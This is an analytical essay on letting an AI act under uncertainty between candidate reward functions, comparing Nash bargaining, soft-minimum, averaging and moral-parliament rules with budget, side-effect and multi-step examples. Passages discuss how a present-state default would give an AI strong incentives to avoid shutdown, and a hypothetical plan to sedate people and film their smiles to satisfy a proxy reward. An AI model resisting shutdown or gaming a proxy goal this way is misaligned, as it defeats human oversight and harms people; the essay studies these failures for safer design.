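Unlike a grant-maker, who can only consider the proposals that arrive, a capable AI can think up new options, including terrible ones. Suppose the AI in the budget example realises that it could spend the whole budget on making people miserable, which scores −1 under R1 and 0 under R2. If the anti-utopia point is calculated over all options, it moves to (−1, 0), and the share for humans drops from a tenth to nothing, even though the AI would never choose to make people miserable.

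This gets worse as the AI becomes more capable, because its worst available option becomes worse. If that option scores −D under every candidate and D is large, the logarithm of each gain is approximately log D + u/D, where u is the option's score under that candidate. Since log D is the same for every option, maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms is approximately the same as maximising the probability-weighted average. If the worst scores differ between candidates, the rule approaches an average in which each candidate's scores are divided by the size of its worst one. In both cases, Nash bargaining is no longer cautious. In the budget example, a D of only 0.125 under both readings is enough for the AI to spend everything on videos.

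Restricting the anti-utopia point to the Pareto frontier excludes the miserable option, since spending everything on videos is better under both readings. It doesn't exclude an option that scores slightly higher than everything else under one candidate. Suppose the AI could sedate people and film their smiles, scoring −1 under R1 and 1.01 under R2. Nothing else scores as high under R2, so this option is on the frontier, and the lowest scores there become −1 under R1 and 0 under R2. The AI then spends everything on ordinary videos, so nobody is sedated, but humans lose their tenth. The random dictator point leads to the same result, because the sedation plan now scores highest under R2 and the lottery scores only −0.8 under R1.

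*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* notes that players often think strategically about their disagreement points, since a better one strengthens their position. Candidate utility functions have no strategies, but delegates in a parliament might. If delegates can add motions and the default depends on the list of motions, R2's delegates have a reason to propose the sedation plan even if they never expect to carry it out.

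A default that doesn't depend on the list of options avoids this. If the disagreement point is that the money stays unspent, R1's disagreement score remains 0 whatever options the AI thinks of. The sedation plan scores below 0 on R1, so it is ineligible, and humans keep their tenth. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention doing nothing as a possible default of this kind, alongside doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Doing nothing seems the natural default for an AI, but it is hard to define.

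### What counts as doing nothing

Researchers who study side effects have worked on this problem in detail. They want an agent to, for example, carry a box across a room without breaking a vase, without anyone having to list every object it should leave alone. A common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on how much the agent has changed the world relative to a baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines with learning agents in small grid worlds.

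The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square nearby. If the person eats the sushi, that can't be undone and counts as a change from the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent is no longer penalized when the person eats the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a change. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior Krakovna and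 colleagues call offsetting.

Their preferred baseline, stepwise inaction, compares the agent's last action with doing nothing at that one step. Delayed effects require an extra calculation. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still unbroken at the next step, so the method predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Combined with a suitable measure of change, stepwise inaction avoided both interference and offsetting in the experiments. The researchers don't claim it is a complete solution.

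Two years later, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) described a basic problem with it. An agent opens the front door to go to the store. From then on, the door stays open by default, so the agent has no incentive to close it. In a more alarming example, an agent accelerates a car towards its destination, with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The car keeps moving by default, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop it.

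Each of these baselines could serve as a disagreement point, but would keep some of its faults. Suppose people's happiness scores 0.3 under R1 today but would slip to 0.1 if the AI did nothing, and R2's disagreement score is 0. Humans get 0.37 of the budget if the default is today's world, and 0.19 if it is inaction. With today's world as the default, the AI makes up for a decline it didn't cause, much as the agent in the restaurant rescued the sushi. People may want that when happiness is at stake, but it would be a nuisance if the AI did the same for R2 when a video studio was going bankrupt.

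Using the present state as the default has two further drawbacks. The first is that the AI could never correct a mistake. Suppose it has adopted the split of 0.1 and 0.9 and then gets strong evidence for R1, so that its credence in R1 rises to 0.99. If its current plan is the disagreement point, it has to keep spending 90% on videos, because every other split is worse under one reading. The second drawback concerns shutdown. In the discussion of Vika's post, the AI researcher Alex Turner wrote that comparing outcomes with the current state creates strong incentives to avoid being shut down. Nash bargaining with that default would have the same problem, because if every candidate scores the world higher with the AI running, shutdown falls below the disagreement point and becomes ineligible.

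If the disagreement point is inaction, letting people switch the AI off is at least eligible, because being off has the same effect as doing nothing. But any option that is better than shutdown under every candidate utility function still ranks higher, so the rule gives the AI no positive reason to accept shutdown.

Offsetting also has a counterpart here. If the disagreement point is the world in which the AI never acted, any happiness the AI has created so far is a gain over the default, and the rule allows the AI to bargain it away later. Stepwise inaction would protect that happiness, but it would also protect R2's gains, so the AI would again be unable to change its mind.

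Baselines and disagreement points also have different purposes. A baseline filters out effects that the agent didn't cause. When a commenter suggested that it should reflect whether the default outcome is good or bad, Vika replied that it is "not intended to indicate what should happen, but rather what happens by default". A disagreement point determines how much each candidate can demand, so it matters a great deal whether the default is good. If the default is a car running into a pedestrian, a candidate that values the pedestrian's safety has to bargain for braking as a gain.

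Turner suggested training a less capable policy to stand in for inaction, so that the baseline would include ordinary behaviour such as staying on the road. Such a policy also looks promising as a disagreement point. For a driving AI, it could be a simple, well-tested driving policy that brakes for pedestrians.

The attainable utility measure, which Turner and colleagues devised and Krakovna and colleagues also tested, comes even closer to Nash bargaining. For each of a set of reward functions, it compares how much the agent could achieve from its new state with how much it could achieve from the baseline state. The penalty is the average size of the difference. Like Nash bargaining, the measure uses several reward functions and a reference point for each, but it penalises gains as well as losses. An action that let the AI achieve much more under every reward function would therefore have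 a large penalty, though Nash bargaining would rate it highly. A designer worried about an AI gaining too much power could use the penalty to limit which plans are open to bargaining.

### Reference points in the other rules

Armstrong's suggestion of adding the logarithms of the rewards sets the disagreement point at zero. Whether zero is a suitable choice depends on how someone labelled the training data. Labelling happy videos 1 and sad ones 0 ranks them the same way as labelling them 0 and −1, but the logarithms are undefined with the second set of labels.

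The soft-minimum depends on a reference point too, since it needs comparable zeros. If the agent counts scores from (d₁, d₂), the budget share for humans with β = 10 becomes

x = 0.39 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

Under the soft-minimum, only the difference between the two reference scores matters. Moving both to 0.3 leaves the share at 0.39, whereas under Nash bargaining it more than triples the share. Moving only R1's to 0.3 raises the share to 0.54, and setting the scores to (0, 0.5) lowers it to 0.14. The soft-minimum therefore avoids some of the problem of choosing a disagreement point, and it always gives an answer, even at (0.6, 0.6). But not knowing where each candidate's zero belongs leaves a designer no better off than not knowing what happens without a bargain.

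The probability-weighted average is the only one of the four rules that doesn't need a zero point. But it does need a common unit, and rescaling the candidates to get one can make the result depend on a reference point again. This is why the rat proposal changed the winner under this rule too. Considering only the Pareto frontier fixes the problem for both rules.

In a moral parliament, the disagreement point is whatever the delegates expect if talks fail. Newberry and Ord's delegates expect a lottery, so their disagreement point is the random dictator point. Their deals have the same weakness, because if R2's delegates came to favour an option that was worse for R1, R1's delegates could hold out for less. Switching to plurality voting would only replace this disagreement point with another, which would leave R1's delegates with no bargaining position.

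### Does the dependence count against bargaining?

One reader of Plant's essay on internal bargaining found the random dictator point quite natural for many decisions, but saw the need to choose any disagreement point as a weakness of the approach. Plant agreed that the question needed more work. He was not convinced by the random dictator point, because delegates who could bargain over time would probably prefer bargaining to a lottery.

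This is a strong objection to Nash bargaining as a general account of how to act under moral uncertainty. On the flat frontier, a suitable disagreement point can produce any split, and if the disagreement point is itself on the frontier, it is the outcome. Someone who says that the rule recommends a tenth for humans needs to explain why the default is (0, 0), and nothing in the structure of the problem explains this.

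The same freedom can be useful for an AI that people build and supervise. Its designers often know something about safe fallbacks that none of the candidates contains, such as that the world was tolerable before the AI arrived, or that a simple controller can bring a vehicle to a stop. They can use that knowledge by describing a fallback situation as the disagreement point, which each candidate then scores on its own scale. They don't have to know how a unit of R1 compares with a unit of R2, which the average requires, or choose a number such as β. The rule then guarantees that no candidate ends up below its score for that situation, however much another candidate would gain.

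Small errors in the disagreement point also do limited damage. If the designers set R1's disagreement score 0.1 too low, humans lose 0.09 of the budget. For an averaging agent on the flat frontier, a small error in the exchange rate between the candidates usually makes no difference, but near the switching point it moves the whole budget from one purpose to the other.

This defence works only if the designers fix the fallback before the AI searches for options, because otherwise the search will move it. The AI must also be able to carry out the fallback, or a failure to agree will leave it with no instructions. Most importantly, the fallback must be acceptable under the right reading. An AI that manages a power grid cannot safely do nothing, and if its disagreement point is a blackout, Nash bargaining counts any service better than a blackout as a gain for everyone.

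## What a single candidate can do to the outcome

A bad disagreement point can let an unlikely candidate determine the whole outcome, as when a score of −9 under R2 results in the whole budget going to humans. A candidate can also dominate if the agent is nearly certain of it, its scores are enormous, it treats every change as a loss, or the list contains many versions of it.

### High credence

Suppose the AI's credence in R2, the video reading, rises from 0.9 to 0.999. The table shows what each rule then gives to humans and how far the result falls short of the highest possible probability-weighted average.

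| Rule | Share for humans, R2 at 0.9 | Share for humans, R2 at 0.999 | Average given up, R2 at 0.9 | Average given up, R2 at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining, disagreement score 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Soft-minimum, β = 10 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Strict minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The average treats the two cases the same. On the flat frontier, R2 takes the whole budget as soon as its credence passes one half. Nash bargaining gives up less to protect R1 as the agent becomes more certain of R2, and so does the soft-minimum, though the amount falls much more slowly. An agent that is 99.9% sure of its goal should probably act mostly on that goal, so the 0.15 under the soft-minimum looks more like excessive influence for R1 than a check on R2.

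In a parliament, the pretended lottery guards against domination by a majority. Bostrom included it to remove the artificial threshold at 50%. With 100 delegates, the 51st is worth far more than the 11th under plurality voting, but under the lottery each adds one percentage point to the chance of winning.

This guard helps a minority only when there is something to trade, and on the flat frontier there is still nothing to trade. On the rounded frontier, raising R2's credence to 0.999 leaves R1 with one delegate in a parliament of 1,000 and narrows the range of splits that both sides prefer to the lottery. Humans can then get between 0.000001 and 0.002 of the budget, down from between 0.01 and 0.19.

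*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion that tried to turn Bostrom's sketch into a precise procedure, contains a starker case. An agent has one decision to make, between A and B. Under one theory, A is vastly worse than B. Under a second theory, which the agent finds slightly more probable, A is a tiny bit better. One contributor points out that any parliament seems bound to choose A, because the first theory's delegates have nothing to offer in return for B. Another suggests adding dummy motions that the agent will never carry out, so that those delegates have votes to trade. That would work, but only by tricking the second theory's delegates into giving up a real decision for a worthless one.

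### Large numbers

Suppose we multiply R1's scores by 1,000, so that spending the whole budget on humans scores 1,000 instead of 1. We can also then subtract 1,000, so that the scores run from −1,000 when humans get nothing to 0 when they get everything. Neither change affects how R1 ranks any option or gamble. The table gives humans' share of the budget in each case.

| Rule | R1 runs from 0 to 1 | R1 runs from 0 to 1,000 | R1 runs from −1,000 to 0 |
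|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict minimum | 0.50 | 1/1,001 | 1 |
| Soft-minimum, β = 10 | 0.39 | 0.0015 | 1 |
| Nash bargaining, money unspent as the disagreement point | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Parliament, if the delegates agree on a split | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When R1 assigns large gains, the average spends the whole budget on humans. The strict minimum spends only about a thousandth of the budget on them, because that already raises R1's score to about 1, as high as R2's best. When R1 assigns large losses instead, it always has the lowest score, so both minimum rules spend everything on humans. An unlikely candidate can therefore dominate the soft-minimum with enormous losses but not with enormous gains. Only Nash bargaining and the parliament are unaffected in both cases.

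Moral philosophers accuse the average of fanaticism because of how it responds to large numbers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who can either save a child's life through a malaria charity or support a group that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. The donor has almost no faith in the religion, but a soul is worth so much under that religion that the average may favour the religious group.

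The problem is worse when a theory treats a wrong as infinitely bad. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. His credence is 0.99 in utilitarianism, which scores the lie at +9.99, and 0.01 in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If that theory scores the lie at minus infinity, the credence-weighted average is also minus infinity, and maximizing it requires Doug to let ten people die.

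Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting the conclusion or saying that people should have no credence, or only an infinitely small one, in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. A credence of zero would mean that Doug was certain no evidence could change his mind, yet he might reconsider if all his intellectual peers came to accept the theory after long reflection. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten lives is infinitely wrong. With infinite scores on both sides, the averages are undefined and the rule gives no recommendation.

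MacAskill and colleagues mainly answer that the same problem arises with uncertainty about ordinary facts, such as a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. The usual proposal is to set upper and lower limits on the scores. This suits an AI whose designers can limit its candidates' scores, but MacAskill and colleagues note that theories with such limits can give bizarre advice near them.

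They also point out that the infinite penalty depends on how one matches the two theories' scales. It appears if saving a life has the same value under both theories. If a lie is instead equally bad under both, saving a life is worth infinitely more under utilitarianism than under the theory that forbids lying. Doug should divide his credence between the two ways of matching. The average then favors lying as long as his credence in utilitarianism matched the second way is at least a 99th of his credence in the absolute ban. This gives the intuitive answer, but it does so by setting one theory with enormous stakes against another.

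Nash bargaining needs no such counterweight, as one can see from the exact form of the condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive for an unlikely theory to get its way. Let H be spending everything on humans, V spending everything on videos, and let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for R1 and R2. The AI chooses H if

p₁/p₂ > [(u₂(V) − u₂(H)) / (u₂(H) − d₂)] × [(u₁(H) − d₁) / (u₁(H) − u₁(V))]

Each fraction divides a difference in one candidate's scores by another difference in the same candidate's scores, so multiplying all of R1's scores by 1,000 doesn't give it more influence. A very low disagreement score for R2 can. If R1 has a credence of 0.01 and a disagreement score of 0, humans get the whole budget only if R2's disagreement score is below −99.

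Newberry and Ord similarly claim that a theory's power in the parliament depends only on its credence, so its delegates can't gain more influence overall by treating more decisions as high-stakes. This is right for the change in the table, because R1's delegates value the lottery at a tenth of their best result whether that result scores 1 or 1,000, so they accept the same deals.

A candidate can gain by making threats. Suppose R1's ten delegates announce that they will vote to destroy every existing video of a happy human unless the others make a deal. Destroying the videos scores −20 under R2 and 0 under R1, so the lottery is now worth −1.1 to R2's delegates and 0 to R1's. If the parliament then reaches the Nash solution with credences as exponents, humans get 0.21 of the budget instead of 0.10. If the two sides bargain as equals, humans get all of it.

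R2's 90 delegates could make their own threat, with nine times the chance of winning the draw, so blackmail wouldn't reliably favour the minority. But the outcome would depend on which side could think of the worst option. In a comment that the *Polymath-style* discussion reproduces, Bostrom says that the delegates should not use blackmail, but admits he has no full specification of what that rules out.

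Ignoring large numbers also has a drawback when the stakes really are large. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that someone almost certain of consequentialism might be right to balk at killing one person for a somewhat greater good, because they still have a little credence in a rule against killing. For an AI with learned reward functions, the case for ignoring large numbers seems stronger, since a candidate's scale may be an accident of training. But Nash bargaining also ignores a candidate's large numbers when they reflect a real disaster.

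### Vetoes

According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, bargaining resists fanaticism because a deal must be acceptable to every party. This requirement also allows a single party to block every deal.

Suppose the budget example has a third candidate, R3, "leave things as they are", which scores 0 if the money stays unspent and loses 1 for each full budget spent, whatever the purpose. An AI whose training punished unwanted side effects could plausibly have such a candidate. The AI gives R3 a credence of 0.001 and splits the rest between R1 and R2 in the same one-to-nine ratio as before.

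If the disagreement point is the unspent budget, R3 makes all spending ineligible under Nash bargaining, so the AI does nothing, even if its credence in R3 is one in a billion. The next table shows how much money stays unspent under each rule.

| Rule | Unspent, credence in R3 of 0.001 | Unspent, credence in R3 of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-minimum, β = 10 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
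| Strict minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Nash bargaining | 1 | 1 |
| Parliament that really holds a lottery, no deals | All of it, with a chance of 0.001 | All of it, with a chance of one in a million |

Averaging would favor R3's preferred option only if R3 lost about 900 points for each budget spent. The lottery gives R3 a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn, and plurality voting gives it no influence.

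The soft-minimum falls between these extremes. With β = 10, a candidate with a credence of 0.001 outweighs all the others together once its score for an option is about 0.69 lower than theirs, because log(1,000)/10 is 0.69. In the example, the AI stops spending when the three effective weights are equal, after spending 0.08 of the budget on humans and 0.30 on videos. If R3 lost 10 points instead of 1 for spending the whole budget, the AI would spend only 0.04 of it, all on videos. So an unlikely candidate doesn't get an absolute veto, but it can come close if its losses are steep enough.

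Doug's case shows how a veto can reproduce the fanatical verdict. Suppose the disagreement point is that Doug doesn't lie, which both theories score at 0. Lying then scores below 0 under the theory that forbids it, so Nash bargaining rules it out and the ten people die. This happens even if the theory treats the lie as a trivial wrong, whereas an unlikely theory controls the average by assigning infinite stakes.

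A different disagreement point would remove R3's veto. In the market that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose, R3's representative owns a thousandth of the money and leaves it unspent, while the others spend theirs. If the disagreement point is a lottery weighted by credence, R3's expected loss is 0.999, and the AI can spend 0.999 of the budget. But removing the veto also removes a guarantee the designers may want, because candidates are protected from outcomes worse than doing nothing only by their power to block them.

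The average also allows something like a veto if some theory doesn't rank all the options. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.9999 in utilitarianism and 0.0001 in a view that one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. The options are to save a hundred lives or to prevent a different person's headache. One way to handle the second view is to consider every complete scoring consistent with it, and to call an option better only if it has the higher average on all of them. Some of these scorings give preventing the headache a trillion and saving the lives 1, so saving the lives doesn't count as better.

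They propose rescaling every such scoring so that it varies as much as utilitarianism's scores do, which stops the trillion from outweighing the rest. Reward functions assign a number to every option, so this kind of veto would matter mainly for an AI whose candidates also included incomplete moral theories.

### Zero gains

A candidate that is indifferent between all the options can disrupt Nash bargaining, even though it opposes none of them, because it makes every product zero. Greaves noticed this in the bargaining version of the parliament. In the budget example, this could be R4, a candidate about the moons of Jupiter, which no way of spending the money can affect. The products stay at zero for any credence in R4 above zero, however small.

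*Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* describes opposite weaknesses in the two methods, with maximisers of the ordinary expectation fanatically pursuing high scores and maximisers of the geometric expectation fanatically avoiding scores of zero.

Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a less extreme case. George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car, and a charity asks him to save a child's life with the money. He is confident in a commonsense morality that permits either choice, but has some credence in a demanding utilitarianism. The commonsense representative gains nothing from any deal, so the product is zero for all of them and can't rank them. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore stipulate that George may give either everything or only the fraction that matches his credence in the demanding view. They like the latitude this leaves him, but an AI in George's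 position would need a further rule to choose.

There are several ways to repair the product, and each gives something up.

1. **A limit.** The essay on the geometric expectation replaces each zero with a small number ε and compares options as ε shrinks to nothing. In terms of candidates, the agent first picks the options that leave the least total credence in candidates with no gain, then maximises the product for the rest. R4 gains nothing from any option, so it drops out and humans get their usual tenth. But the first step has absolute priority. Suppose option A gives a gain of 0.9 to candidates with a total credence of 0.999 and nothing to the last one, while option B gives a gain of 0.01 to all of them. The limit selects B.
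2. **A fixed floor.** The designer could leave ε at some small value, such as one millionth. The AI would then choose A over B, and would choose B only if ε were below about 10⁻¹⁹⁵⁰. However, a floor of one millionth means something different when a candidate's scores run to 1,000 than when they run to 1, so the designer has to express it as a fraction of each candidate's range. The result then depends on which options set that range.
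3. **Counting losses as zero gains.** This extends the limit to R3, which then loses its veto, because any spending leaves only a thousandth of the credence without a gain. Once R3 is in that group, though, the size of its loss no longer matters. The AI would treat a scratch and a catastrophe alike, as long as only R3 registered the difference.
4. **A threshold.** The agent could ignore every candidate with a credence below, say, 0.01. This isn't the same as Ross's second reply, since the agent keeps its credence in the candidate and can bring it back if new evidence arrives. But a candidate like R3 would go from no influence to complete control as its credence crossed the line. The right goal may also be among the ones that the agent ignores, which is a serious risk if learning favours simple proxies.

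Another fault of the threshold is that its effect depends on how the list divides up the candidates. If R1 appeared in eleven versions with credences of about 0.009 each, the agent would ignore all of them, and humans would get nothing.

### Copies and near-copies

A process that generates candidates may well produce many versions of one idea. If exact copies split a fixed total credence, they don't change the results of the weighted formulas or the strict minimum, and distort only the other unweighted formulas.

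The formulas' immunity does not extend to the credences. Suppose a generator produces 99 versions of the video reading and one version of the happiness reading, and the agent, having no better information, gives each a credence of 0.01. Nash bargaining then gives humans 0.01 of the budget, the soft-minimum with β = 10 gives them 0.27, and the average still gives them nothing. None of the weighted rules can correct for this, because they take the credences as given. Only the strict minimum would still split the budget evenly, because it does not use credences.

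Newberry and Ord argue that copies are harmless in the parliament because delegates vote as individuals, so it makes no difference whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism or nine represent each of ten varieties "that all have the same views on this choice". That condition matters if, for example, R2 comes in ten varieties with nine delegates each, and each variety prefers a slightly different style of video but likes the others nearly as much. The pretended lottery then backfires as it did at Kira's dinner. R2's delegates see no reason to unite behind one style, so humans win with 10 votes against 9 for each style, and the agent spends the whole budget on a reading with a credence of 0.1.

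In this example the error favours the goal the developers wanted, but it could just as easily favour any other unlikely candidate that avoided splitting its vote. Actually holding the lottery would remove the problem, but it would have the drawback that the pretence was meant to avoid. The agent could also add up the votes for similar options, but then someone would have to decide which options are similar.

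Copying a candidate also changes the outcome when candidates bargain as equals from a lottery. On the rounded frontier, listing R2 as nine copies with a credence of 0.1 each cuts the share for humans from about 0.08 to about 0.03. With credences as exponents, the share is 0.03 either way, but credence then counts twice, in the lottery and in the exponents. Contributors to the *Polymath-style* discussion disagreed about which version was right. One thought that two theories should bargain as equals because the lottery already reflects their credences, then noticed that a product over all the delegates gives the theories unequal exponents.

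Near-copies also affect the cautious rules, because each one is another chance for a low score. Suppose the variants' scores for an option are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of ten will be about 0.15 below the average, and the lowest of a hundred about 0.25 below. Under the strict minimum, a longer list therefore makes the agent more pessimistic about any option on which the variants differ, even if the evidence is otherwise unchanged. The weighted soft-minimum with β = 10 settles at about 0.05 below the average, however many variants the generator adds.

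Adding exact copies of a candidate does not change the result of Nash bargaining, but adding near-copies can easily change it, because each candidate has a veto. If each variant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring everything except the fallback as a loss, a list of 1,000 independent variants has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does, and a list of 5,000 has a 99% chance. The AI will then do nothing, even if its credence in that variant is minute. A designer who generates many candidates to make sure that the right one is included will almost certainly need one of the repairs.

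Merging near-copies before assigning credences is a natural precaution, but it is hard to decide which candidates are near-copies. Two candidates may agree on every ordinary option and differ only on extreme ones, which a strong optimiser is likely to consider. R1 and R2 agree on every video in the training data, so a test that compared them only on those videos would merge them, and the AI would lose the disagreement that gave it reason to be cautious.

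## One decision at a time or the whole future at once

The budget example is a single decision, but an AI that acts over time makes many. Under either Nash bargaining or the moral parliament, the agent can choose differently depending on whether it makes its decisions one by one or together. Making them one by one can lead to a worse outcome by every candidate utility function.

### Jenny's two choices

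In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to local homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing one person over letting two die, and strongly favours giving to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless. The table gives each combination's score under utilitarianism, then under common-sense morality.

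| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Suppose Jenny applies Nash bargaining to the killing decision alone, with each theory's lower score as its disagreement score. If she kills with probability *q*, utilitarianism gains *q* and common-sense morality gains 19(1 − *q*). The product of these gains is highest at *q* = 1/2, and replacing 19 with any other positive number would not change this. The choice of charity also comes out at 1/2, so Jenny tosses a separate coin for each decision, and her expected score is 0 under both theories. One time in four she kills someone and also gives to the homeless, which scores −9 under both theories.

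Suppose she instead treats the two choices as one decision with four options. The lowest score on the Pareto frontier is −10 under each theory. Measured from there, letting two die and reducing extinction risk gains 19 under each theory, while the pair of coin tosses gains only 10. Nash bargaining therefore picks the first option, a compromise that scores 9 under both theories. It would do so for any credence in utilitarianism between 0.05 and 0.95, because moving away from the compromise raises the score under one theory by 1 point for every 19 points it lowers the score under the other.

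The soft-minimum has the same problem if Jenny may use weighted coins. With β = 10 and these scores, she kills with probability 0.49 when she considers that choice alone, but picks the compromise when she considers both choices together.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the joint version as more fundamental. The model can capture how important the killing is in common-sense morality, relative to other considerations, only if it includes other choices. But the fullest version would cover every choice Jenny could ever face, and nobody could write that down or solve it. A usable theory therefore needs smaller problems whose answers approximate the answer to the full one. Since there is no privileged way to divide up a life, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt require the answers to agree across many different divisions, a condition they call small-world consistency. Nash bargaining violates this condition.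 The two coin tosses are worse than the compromise according to both theories, so nobody can defend the tosses as a fair balance between them.

### Two days of the budget example

The budget example shows the same thing with unequal credences. Suppose the AI gets one budget on Monday and another on Tuesday. On Monday film studios are expensive, so spending the whole budget on videos scores only 0.1 under R2, while spending it all on humans scores 1 under R1. On Tuesday, spending it all on humans scores 0.1 under R1, and spending it all on videos scores 1 under R2. The credences are still 0.1 and 0.9, and the disagreement scores are 0.

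| Rule | Total scores, one day at a time (R1, R2) | Total scores, both days together (R1, R2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.11, 0.99 | 1, 1 |
| Soft-minimum, β = 10 | 0.15, 0.59 | 1, 1 |

If the AI decides one day at a time, Nash bargaining gives humans a tenth of each budget, because the split doesn't depend on Monday being a good day for helping people. If it decides both days together, Nash bargaining spends Monday's budget on humans and Tuesday's on videos. Maximizing the average gives the second plan either way, though by a small margin, since spending Monday's budget on humans adds 0.10 to the average and spending it on videos adds 0.09. If the credence in R1 were 0.05, maximizing the average would put everything into videos, again however the AI grouped the days.

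### How much a parliament should decide at one sitting

A parliament that sits separately on each day has the same problem. If the delegates agree to split each budget by credence, the totals are 0.11 for R1 and 0.99 for the other utility function. If they met once for both days, R1's ten delegates could give up Tuesday's budget in return for Monday's. Both totals would then be 1, so all 100 delegates would gain.

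Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in how much Kira's parliament should decide at once. It could decide one dinner, her dinners in general, or everything she will ever do. A wider decision gives the delegates more to trade, and deciding her whole life in a single sitting would avoid arbitrary boundaries. But that negotiation would be too complex to give her much practical guidance.

They suggest using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly well defined. They point out that rival approaches also take the decision as given. They leave open when to convene, how to define the options and when to repeal an earlier decision.

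This is reasonable advice for a person, who can often see that two decisions belong together. The designer of an AI would have to turn it into a rule, and different rules would favour different candidates. In separate sittings with no deals between delegates, R2's majority takes both budgets and R2 scores 1.1, compared with 1 under the deal. R2's delegates would therefore do best if the parliament never discussed the two days together.

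### Keeping a running total

An agent that can't plan its whole future can still keep track of what each candidate has already received. Suppose Jenny has let two people die, which utilitarianism accepted in return for the donation. The only results still possible are (9, 9) and (−10, 10). If she keeps the earlier disagreement point of −10 for each theory, Nash bargaining selects reducing extinction risk, as agreed. If she treats the donation as a new problem, she tosses a coin, and half the time utilitarianism gets nothing for its concession.

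Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent earns several kinds of reward at once, have studied how to keep such accounts. At every step each reward function returns a number, and there are three natural places to apply an aggregation rule:

- to the rewards at each step, adding up the results
- to the total that each reward function has given by the end of a run, averaging the results over the possible runs (the *expected scalarised return*)
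- to the average total under each reward function over all possible runs (the *scalarised expected return*)

With the probability-weighted average, all three give the same answer. With a product, the first differs from the others even when nothing is random. Suppose one plan earns rewards of (3, 1) and then (1, 3), and another earns (2, 2) twice. Both plans have totals of (4, 4), and the product of those totals is 16. The products at each step are 3 and 3 for the first plan but 4 and 4 for the second, so a product applied step by step penalises taking turns, even though each candidate gets the same total under both plans. A soft-minimum applied step by step does the same.

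Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give an example that separates the other two. An agent passes through a first step that pays nothing, then chooses between rewards of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). If it maximises the product of the totals in each run, it picks (4, 4), with a product of 16. If it maximises the product of the average totals, it tosses a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9). The averages are then 5 and 5, with a product of 25, although every actual run has a product of 9. This is the coin toss that troubled Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. (Kim and colleagues note earlier advice that averaging first suits an agent that will repeat the task many times, and averaging last suits one that acts once.)

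They then change the first step so that it pays (2, 0). The three rewards on offer after that are unchanged, but the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9). The products are 11, 24 and 27, so the best choice is now (1, 9). The next table adds a case where the first step pays (4, 0) and compares the rules with equal credences.

| Reward already earned | Average picks | Product of totals picks | Soft-minimum of totals picks, β = 10 |
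|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| 2, 0 | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | (1, 9) | (4, 4) |
| 4, 0 | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | (1, 9) | (1, 9) |

If a candidate has already received a total of *A*, its term in the Nash rule is log(*A* + *u* − *d*). A candidate with no past gains and a disagreement score of *d* − *A* would have the same term, so past gains weaken a candidate's bargaining position. In the soft-minimum, exp(−β(*A* + *u*)) equals exp(−β*A*) times exp(−β*u*), so past gains act like a cut in the candidate's credence.

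The result also depends on when the running total starts. Suppose the AI has already spent ten budgets on videos and now adopts Nash bargaining. If it counts from today, humans get a tenth of the eleventh budget. If it counts from the beginning, R1 has 0 and R2 has 10, so humans get the whole eleventh budget. It is hard to see why the earlier spending should count when R1 and R2 are rival guesses about one goal.

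### What the computation costs

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a plan as the next reward plus the value of whatever follows. This lets an agent choose well based only on its present situation. Products and soft-minima of total rewards don't split up in this way.

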